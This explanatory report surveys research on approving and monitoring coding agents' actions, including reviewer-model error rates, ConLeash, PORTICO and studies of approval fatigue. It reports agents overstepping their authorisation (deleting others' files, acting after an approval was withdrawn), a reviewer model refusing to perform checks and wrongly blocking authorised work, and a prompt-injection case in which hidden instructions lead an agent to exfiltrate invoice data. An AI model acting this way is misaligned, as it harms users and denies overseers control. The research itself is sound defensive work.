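In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a recent version of Claude Code and added two coding agents with similar reviewers, OpenAI's Codex and the Qwen Team's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of the overreaching actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked some authorised actions. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than overreaching ones, but the difference between these rates was not statistically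 significant in any of the three products.

The researchers found that of the 143 actions counted as overreach across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only that user's own files, but the request doesn't say so.

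To see whether the missing rules were the problem, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files owned by a particular person in a particular project. They then gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Product | Overreaching actions | Approved under the original request | Approved with the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
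|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The Claude Code figures are rough. The reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. But the improvement is large in every product, and both kinds of error fell, whereas a reviewer that had only become more cautious would also have blocked more authorised work.

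Stronger models didn't produce the same improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach when the researchers switched to a stronger model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do any of the second-stage checks, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

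It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for breaking a rule that nobody had told it, but Anthropic's own standard is that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised, and the agent chose whose files to delete. In these tests the reviewers mostly treated silence about the limits as permission. A person could ask the user what the limits were, but auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask.

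The agents themselves also behaved better when they were told the limits. All three repeated the full set of tasks with the scope stated, and none proposed an overreaching action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, though, so every statement was complete and correct. They didn't test whether users could write such statements, or what happens when a statement is incomplete or wrong.

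Some errors remained even with the scope stated. A reviewer checking an order to cancel a job by its number needs to know whose job it is, and that information may appear only in the results of an earlier lookup. In a version of the test that ran several models through the same procedure, reviewers missed 60% of the overreaching cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Claude Code withholds such results to protect the reviewer from manipulation, and the additional missed cancellations are a drawback of that choice.

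Codex had a different problem. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In nearly every case, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A reviewer that works this way is partly judging whether the user would mind the action, rather than whether the user permitted it.

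### Clear requests with hidden effects

Even a specific request can leave out some of a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables.

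The user had authorised the command, but presumably not the damage. A reviewer that only compares the command with the user's words will miss the problem, because the two match. It also needs information about what the command will do. In these cases, the researchers' alternative got that information by first running the command in an isolated copy and reporting the effects.

### Whether users can understand and adjust the reviewer

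Another objection is that a reviewer's decisions are opaque and hard to tailor. A standing rule is a line of text that the user can read, but a reviewer's decision comes from a model, and as recently as September most blocked actions came with only the words "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explained that the reviewer usually scored each action for severity without writing out a reason.

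Anthropic has since improved this. When the reviewer blocks an action, users can now usually see which rule it applied, such as "Data Exfiltration" (sending data somewhere it shouldn't go), and look up the full wording. They can also add their own rules in ordinary language, mark servers as trusted, or require a prompt for particular commands. For example, a team could write that the agent must never change the files that control the team's live systems.

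This answers much of the complaint about tailoring, at least for people willing to write rules. For those who aren't, Claude Code can draft a description of their trusted systems, based partly on their existing allow rules and the servers the agent contacted in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft at once, so a single click on a long list can again turn past behaviour into permission.

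The explanations also help more when the reviewer wrongly blocks an action than when it wrongly allows one. After a block, the user sees the name of the rule and can correct the mistake. Claude Code shows no such notice for a wrongly allowed action, and the user may never learn which request or earlier approval the reviewer took as consent.

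## The view that an approval covers only what the user was shown

Yang and colleagues found that reviewer models make far fewer mistakes when a request specifies exactly which items the agent may touch. Supporters of a stricter view would build limits like these into every approval. They see the public push as a mistake about scope. All twenty earlier pushes went to the private repository, so the developer's approvals, however carefully given, didn't cover a push to a public one.

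Mistakes of this kind are easy to make with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as email and file storage. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that many applications offer only two ways to approve an MCP tool: once, or always. But users can tell little from a tool's name about what a particular use of it will do. The same email tool can send a brochure to a customer or a confidential report to a stranger, and a user who clicks "always allow" for the brochure has also authorised sending the report. Limiting the approval to one project doesn't solve this, because while the agent works in that project, the tool can still reach files elsewhere on the computer.

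*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most deployed agents ask about one command or call at a time, and that some also let users grant permission for a whole session or longer. Li and colleagues built the system ConLeash to offer choices in between.

### How ConLeash compares a new action with an old approval

ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call before it runs. A language model first turns the call into a description with four parts:

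| Part of the description | Possible values | Example: searching a sales folder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the input comes from | One exact item, its parent folder, anywhere on the computer, the agent's own context, an internal network, the public internet | The parent folder |
| Where the output goes | The same list | The agent's own context |
| How sensitive the data is | Sensitive or not | Not sensitive |
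| What effects the call has | Reading, writing, deleting, running code, starting a process | Reading |

Data counts as sensitive if the user has marked its location as sensitive or if it derives from other sensitive data. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, for example, the archive is sensitive too.

Ordinary program code then compares the description with the user's earlier decisions. Write a new call as (i, o, s, E), for input, output, sensitivity and effects, and an earlier approval as (i′, o′, s′, E′). The approval covers the call only if all four parts fit:

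i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "falls within". An exact file falls within its folder, which falls within the computer, and an internal network falls within the external one. The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so permission to read and write covers reading, but permission to read doesn't cover writing. Because every part must fit, broad permission in one respect can't make up for missing permission in another.

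If an approval covers the call, ConLeash lets it run. If the call breaks one of the user's absolute prohibitions, ConLeash blocks it, whatever else the user has approved. ConLeash asks the user when no rule covers the call, or when the most specific rules that cover it conflict.

### Turning a choice into a limited rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product, and the agent tries to search `/project/sales/` for the price. ConLeash lets the user allow the search for only the current file or for the whole folder, and the user picks the folder. ConLeash then saves a rule that allows reading within that folder, so later searches there run without a prompt.

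The agent then uses the same search tool on `/home/`, which holds personal files. The tool still only reads, and the results go to the agent's context. But the input now comes from outside the sales folder, so the first comparison fails and ConLeash prompts the user again. A tool-wide "always allow" would have let the search run.

The user might approve this search too. In Li and colleagues' example, the agent then compresses a sensitive file from the home directory and tries to email it. The user had said at the start that the agent must never send files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. ConLeash blocks the email because the archive is still sensitive.

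The four parts alone are sometimes too coarse. Two folders in the same project, one for source code and one for secrets, can have identical descriptions, so ConLeash can attach a path to a rule. It can also widen a rule. If the user has always allowed reading `main.py` and `utils.py`, a single rule for the folder containing them would cover both and avoid later prompts. Ideally, ConLeash would find the smallest set of rules that reproduces every past decision, but in practice it lists a few wider versions of the current request and lets the user choose one. Hedwig instead estimates from past answers how far a developer's trust extends.

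### How well ConLeash works

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces (sequences of tool calls) for 13 MCP servers, including those for Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote the traces and the researchers reviewed them. In a typical trace, the early calls establish an approval and a later one goes beyond it. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations, meaning calls that went beyond an approval or broke a prohibition.

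The researchers derived the correct answers from ConLeash's own rules, so a high score shows only that the language model usually describes calls correctly and that the software applies the rules as designed, not that users would set the same limits. Small errors also add up over a long task. ConLeash got every decision right in 82.6% of traces that used several servers, compared with 96.1% of those that used one. It was also slow because the language model took 4.69 seconds to describe each call, though the comparison itself took only 8.2 milliseconds.

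The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. They judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed the boundary of an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a tool-wide "always allow" caught none. In one session, after working in one project, the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation.

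The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's definition of a boundary. They don't call the result a failure of auto mode, which looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. To catch those 278 crossings, ConLeash would have had to interrupt people on about one call in five, even without any false alarms.

In a separate study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-wide prompts on replayed tasks. They chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, but the unscoped version in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls under ConLeash, so those calls needed no new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

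This is decent evidence that people will grant a lasting permission more readily when they can limit it. But 16 people is a small sample, and one of the researchers moderated every session, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Granting more lasting permissions is also an improvement only if people choose suitable limits, and the researchers counted which options people chose but not how many harmful actions those choices let through.

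### Approvals that expire

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ConLeash has no way to express "allow this for today". A user who let an agent search the sales folder to answer one customer may not want it searching there next month.

An expiry time is only a partial solution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast the task or expire halfway through it. Asking for renewal too often also tires users and encourages them to choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

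A permission can instead end when the work that needed it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then asks for a second file that the change also affects. PORTICO grants access to the second file and revokes that access once the tests pass.

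In PORTICO's tests, agents tried ten times to reuse a permission after the relevant subtask had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while a version that granted the same permissions without ending them allowed all ten. The two versions completed the tasks equally well. However, someone has to describe the task well beforehand, specifying which extra files the agent may request and what event ends each permission.

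### Approvals for one exact action

The strictest approach ties an approval to a single action. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, teaches that an approval should cover "one exact effect", never a goal. In its example, software prepares to publish a quiz and shows the operator the course, the students, the opening times and a digital fingerprint of the questions. The operator's approval lasts 15 minutes and works once. Just before publishing, the software checks the details again, and if any have changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

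The last check matters because what a command does can change after the user approves it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version under the old approval.

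Agents don't reliably notice such changes on their own. In a further experiment, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while an agent was working. When nothing alerted the agents to the change, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 of 36. When they received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one unauthorised action and Sonnet 5.5 completed none. When they were only given a way to look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol completed two, but Sonnet 5.5 completed 22. A check built into the service that carries out the action doesn't depend on the agent looking up the status.

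However, exact approvals can be too strict. In one test, the agents requested two changes to the same support ticket and received approval for both. The first change gave the ticket a new version number. The software then refused the second change because its approval applied only to the old version.

Exact checks can allow standing permissions. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" rule if the software records a scope that covers the operation's full input and checks each new action against that scope. A rule for reading one folder could meet this standard, but recording only the tool's name would not be enough.

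### Approved steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even an exact description of the next action can leave out what makes it objectionable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the user can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

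Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers to review requests like this one. Each person used one of four versions of the approval screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
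| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original instructions beside the exact action, with a plain description of their combined effect. For the invoice request, the reviewer reads that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. The reviewer can also open the records this description is based on.

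Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, not from arranging it better. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have made no difference. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with each version.

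The experiment supports the idea that people can consent properly only to what they have seen. But it also shows that seeing the facts isn't enough, because people with the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer and people have other work to do.

Software can catch some of these cases without relying on the reviewer. The ledger draws on a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the combined effect with the user's instructions. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

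ConLeash also tracks sensitive data, but if the invoices are sensitive, its simple label would also apply to anything derived from them, including the totals that the user wants to send. A rule against sending sensitive data outside the company would then block both files. The user distinguished between the two files, and a useful approval has to preserve that distinction.

### Whether a limited scope is enough

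A user can choose a scope as carelessly as they click "yes". Thirteen of the 16 people in the ConLeash study said they used "always allow" just to make prompts stop, and someone with that motive could easily pick the widest option on the list. Li and colleagues reply that a careless choice does less damage when it has limits, because the agent must ask again before going past them. This is an advantage over a tool-wide permission, but it shrinks as the scope gets wider.

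The categories may also miss what the user cares about. Suppose the developer's private and public repositories are both on the public internet. ConLeash could give a push to either one the same four-part description, since both pushes send code to an external network. The developer cares about who can read the code, which none of the four parts records. A rule that names the private repository would solve the problem if the developer chose it. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a rule against inviting outsiders to calendar events, because ConLeash couldn't distinguish internal email addresses from external ones.

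More categories would catch more of these differences, but each one gives an action another way to fall outside an earlier approval and trigger a prompt. To reduce the number of prompts, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests grouping related calls into one clearly scoped request. An agent could first get permission for limited exploration, use what it learns to make a plan, and then ask once for any extra access the plan needs. The user would make fewer and more informative decisions, but could miss an unwanted permission among the reasonable ones in a long request.

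Limits on what an approval covers have no effect when an application runs tools without requesting approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits that support MCP. By default, 32 of them run tools without any approval step. The researchers also paired the 25 applications in that group with tools that can do serious damage, such as deleting data or moving money. In 60.7% of the pairings, nothing required a person's approval.

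If the applications asked about every tool not labelled as safe, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%, but people would face many more needless prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairings with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Even when the user sees the exact command, it can have hidden effects, like the database update that also deleted three tables. Commands that build or install software often start other scripts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. Forty of the records left out at least one type of effect, such as changing files or using the network. The number fell to 17 when the researchers added what each kind of command normally does, and to 13 when they also used information from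 the project's files.

Zhang and colleagues then tried predicting the missing effects and adding them to the approval before the command ran. Their system asked for another approval in 17 of 18 test cases, and in nine of those the command had no extra type of effect. With a less demanding rule, the system asked in only seven cases, but it missed two of the seven commands whose effects went beyond what their kind of command normally does.

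## The view that users should write the rules themselves

ConLeash limits what an approval covers, but it still asks for the approval in the middle of a task, when the user mostly wants the work to continue. Supporters of user-written rules want people to decide earlier. Another set of lecture slides from UT Austin advises students to decide once, deliberately, what the agent can touch and when it must ask, "instead of clicking through prompts".

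A user who writes a rule before the work starts has time to think, because no task is waiting for the answer. The user can also read the rule later, and nobody has to infer it from past approvals. Claude Code's `/permissions` screen lists every rule with the settings file it came from, and if the user removes one, the change applies from the agent's next tool call. The list also includes rules saved with a hurried "don't ask again", so a rule's presence there doesn't prove that the user thought carefully about it.

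### Rules that software enforces

A written rule protects the user only if something enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* begins with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Her rule was only text for the model to follow, and the agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. It didn't stop when she told it to.

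Anthropic distinguishes instructions from permission rules. Instructions in the conversation or in a project's instruction file influence what Claude tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows. Permission rules do change what it allows, because ordinary program code applies them, as it does Hedwig's hard constraints. A "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode, and neither the reviewer model nor a later request from the user can override it.

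In 12 of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, ordinary code or the user, rather than a model, decides whether an action breaks a rule. At the other extreme, some designs rely on what the researchers call "best-effort compliance" from the agent. None of the 21 comes with a formal proof that its enforcement works.

Enforced rules also have weaknesses. Claude Code's rules for terminal commands match the command's text, so they can fail to match when the same program is run in a different form. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is written.

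The push example is hard to cover with these rules too. If the developer denies `git push *`, Claude Code also blocks pushes to the private server, and an "allow" rule can't make an exception to a "deny" rule. A rule that names the public repository works only when the command also names it. The developer could write an "ask" rule for all pushes, but that would bring back the twenty prompts.

### From plain words to enforced rules

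Most people will never write a rule like `git push *`, so some systems accept ordinary language. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request to grant access to the calendar for July, and a language model turns it into a formal permission. The user can check and edit the permission before it takes effect. If the agent later tries something the permission doesn't cover, the system displays what is missing. But permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't guarantee that the agent loses access, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps.

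Yan built a program that lets people write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A language model labels each tool by what it can do, and ordinary code then applies the user's rules to the labels. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's full set of action labels matched the human annotators' 69% of the time, and its main label matched 90% of the time.

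In a simulation on all 120 tools that the annotators had labelled, "never" rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so error rates in everyday use may be lower. Still, a rule written in plain words depends on how a model interprets the tool, even when code does the blocking.

### Yan's experiment

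Yan then tested whether user-written rules protect people, using fixed labels so that the model's mistakes couldn't affect the result. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach:

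- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. Real reviewers miss some overreach, so this one was unusually good.

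The third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
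|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer, but the second difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

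The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved over a single day was too small and uncertain to count as a benefit. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they had blocked.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the overreaching actions therefore triggered a prompt, and participants usually approved them.

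| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The weak protection therefore came mostly from rules that left the decision to a person, not from rules that allowed too much. The "never" rules stopped every overreaching action they covered.

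The 16 "never" rules also stopped 11 actions that the user's tasks required. Ten of the rules covered private information, which no required action involved, and they blocked 20 overreaching actions. The other six blocked 11 overreaching actions and all 11 required ones. A ban on all sending, for example, would have stopped the public post about the trip but also the reply to a dinner invitation. With categories this broad, "ask" was often a sensible choice.

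Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Before the day began, participants had judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a person gave the same firm answer, "automatically" or "never", to both examples, but the person set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. Yan concludes that people are often willing to state a preference but not to commit to a rule that settles future decisions.

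Developers may be reluctant for similar reasons. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied sometimes set limits in advance, but their decisions also depended on whether an action fitted the task, how risky it was and where the agent was running. A person can't know all of this when writing a rule.

### How to read the approvals

The high approval rate in the rule-writing group may be misleading. The other two groups saw prompts for all seven overreaching actions, but the rule-writers saw prompts only for those covered by an "ask" rule. People who would have refused an action may have chosen "never" for it, so their refusals would not have been counted.

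This can't explain the whole gap. Of all overreaching actions, whether or not they led to a prompt, 60% went ahead in the rule-writing group and 40% in the group that approved each action. But the experiment doesn't show why the rule-writers approved more, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan did not collect people's reasons.

The main comparison was also not fully randomised. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the original participants, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The later recruitment is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though only 16 of the original participants had written rules.

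Not every approval was a mistake. Yan defined overreach by what the day's tasks required, not by what the participant wanted. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about calling the airport said yes, as did 88% of the people asked to approve every action. Many of them probably thought the call was a good idea. A person who is shown an unrequested action and agrees to it has authorised it, even if the original task didn't require it.

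Some approvals are harder to interpret this way. In 56 cases, the rule-writers were asked to approve an overreaching action after answering "never" to the matching example at the start. They approved 24 of these actions. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have approved without reading carefully.

People's quick answers can differ from their later judgment. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, when a model disagreed with a user's decision about a smartphone permission, the user preferred the model's choice on follow-up 49% of the time.

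The participants also had little at stake. The session took about 11 minutes, and the assistant couldn't spend their money or read their messages. A session this short can't show whether people would learn which rules they need over months of real use, especially after a mistake that harmed them, or whether they would get tired of their own "ask" rules.

### Whether a rule from one case fits the next

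If people won't commit in advance, software could draft a rule from a decision they have already made. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) present a system for comparing such designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three types of simulated user. One was the assistant that Yan cites, whose rules didn't always fit the next case.

An example from Brigham and colleagues suggests why. Someone emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. Suppose the user approves the request because it comes from a cousin, and the agent drafts a rule that relatives may have the family's plans. The next request could come from someone who only claims to be a relative. The user said yes because they knew the cousin, and the rule leaves that out.

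Brigham and colleagues found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI can reduce the effort of deciding. No single design worked best in every setting. The tests used simulated users, so they can't show whether real people would notice that a drafted rule was too broad.

*Contextual Agent Security* objects more generally that hand-written policies and confirmations were good enough for software with a few narrow uses, but a general-purpose assistant works in too many different situations for people to cover by hand. It proposes generating a policy for each context when the agent needs it. That would save the user work, but the user would no longer have written the rule, which is much of this view's appeal.

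Yan suggests a compromise in which the software proposes a narrow rule after repeated approvals and the user confirms it. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. It could also show examples of what a rule would cover before the user accepts it.

In the push example, this might mean proposing a rule to the developer that allows pushes to the private repository and requires approval for any other destination. That rule would have triggered a prompt before the public push. Yan hasn't tested the idea, and the developer could accept a badly written rule as quickly as they approved any of the twenty pushes.

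## Do repeated approvals show preference or habit?

Yan's compromise and Hedwig both start from repeated approvals, so both depend on what those approvals show. The developer who approved twenty pushes may have wanted every one of them or may have stopped reading after the third, and the record looks the same either way. It helps to know whether people approve requests that they clearly shouldn't.

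### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

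Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so a person checking after the reviewer would have added very little protection here.

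Preference is a poor explanation for the 910 approvals, since hardly anyone wants an agent to run a clearly dangerous command. Some testers may not have been paying attention, but others may have read the command without seeing the danger, or seen it and not minded because the files weren't theirs.

The trend within sessions is more direct evidence of habit. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Repetition during the session might explain that fall, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may already have had a habit of approving from their ordinary work, or they may never have seen a reason to worry.

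The fall could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. If the testers who got that far were the fastest clickers, they might have missed the command at any point in the session.

The testers were also being paid to work on a project that wasn't their own, and they had nothing to lose from a wrong approval. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The company was also again assessing its own product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands.

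People did much better in other experiments. In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked about every action refused about 60% of the overreach. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on which screen they saw.

One likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were more common in the two smaller experiments. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking for them. If that explains the gap, the two smaller experiments overstate how well prompts work in everyday use, where bad requests are rare. But the studies also differed in their participants, actions and screens, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the frequency of bad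 requests.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users as a sign that many of them click through reflexively. The company also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the inference much weaker. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them unacceptable. A developer who reads each request and judges it correctly approves 990, or 99%. A developer who never looks approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, even though the second developer misses all ten unacceptable requests.

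OpenAI has evidence that the share of acceptable requests is this high. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox and needs approval for those that go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer model that can give this approval instead of the user. The model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users inside OpenAI had approved in March 2026. It doesn't get tired or hurried, so its approvals can't come from fatigue.

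The reviewer's agreement doesn't prove that the users were right. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, so it misses some problems too. The sample also contained no requests that users had refused. Still, if a model that examines every request approves about 99% of them, careful users could easily approve 97%.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so as a group they don't approve everything they see. But Anthropic doesn't break down the figures by user, so the people who reject plans may not be the same people who approve every prompt.

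The approval rate has also risen from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. Users approving more out of habit could explain the rise, but so could agents making fewer bad requests or a change in who uses the product.

### What people want when they write a standing rule

Writing a standing rule takes more effort than clicking to approve, so it should be better evidence of what the user wants. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a handwritten rule for terminal commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any terminal command and another 43% have a broad rule for Python or a similar language, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule.

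A developer who allows every `python` command was probably tired of being asked, though they might mean that any Python program is safe to run on this computer. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI, who presumably know what such a rule permits. One user had set Codex to start further Codex sessions in its unrestricted mode without asking. Rules like these show a firm preference about interruptions but give little evidence of which actions the user would accept.

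Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a terminal command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two very different decisions. Someone who stops the prompts for `npm test` has given up much less control than someone who stops them all. Anthropic's finding that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off is clearer.

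Experienced Claude Code users turn off manual approval more often than new users, according to an Anthropic analysis of usage up to early 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people approving each step at first, then letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

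This counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they are checking for unauthorised actions. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

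### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Usage data can't show why someone clicked. Salerno and colleagues asked 18 people directly, in interviews between June and August 2026. They recruited the interviewees mainly through professional contacts. Fourteen used agents every day, and twelve used Claude Code. The researchers then used the interview findings to design a survey testing whether a larger group recognised the same behaviour. Of the 115 participants, 107 answered the questions about permission prompts, and they could agree with more than one statement.

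| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
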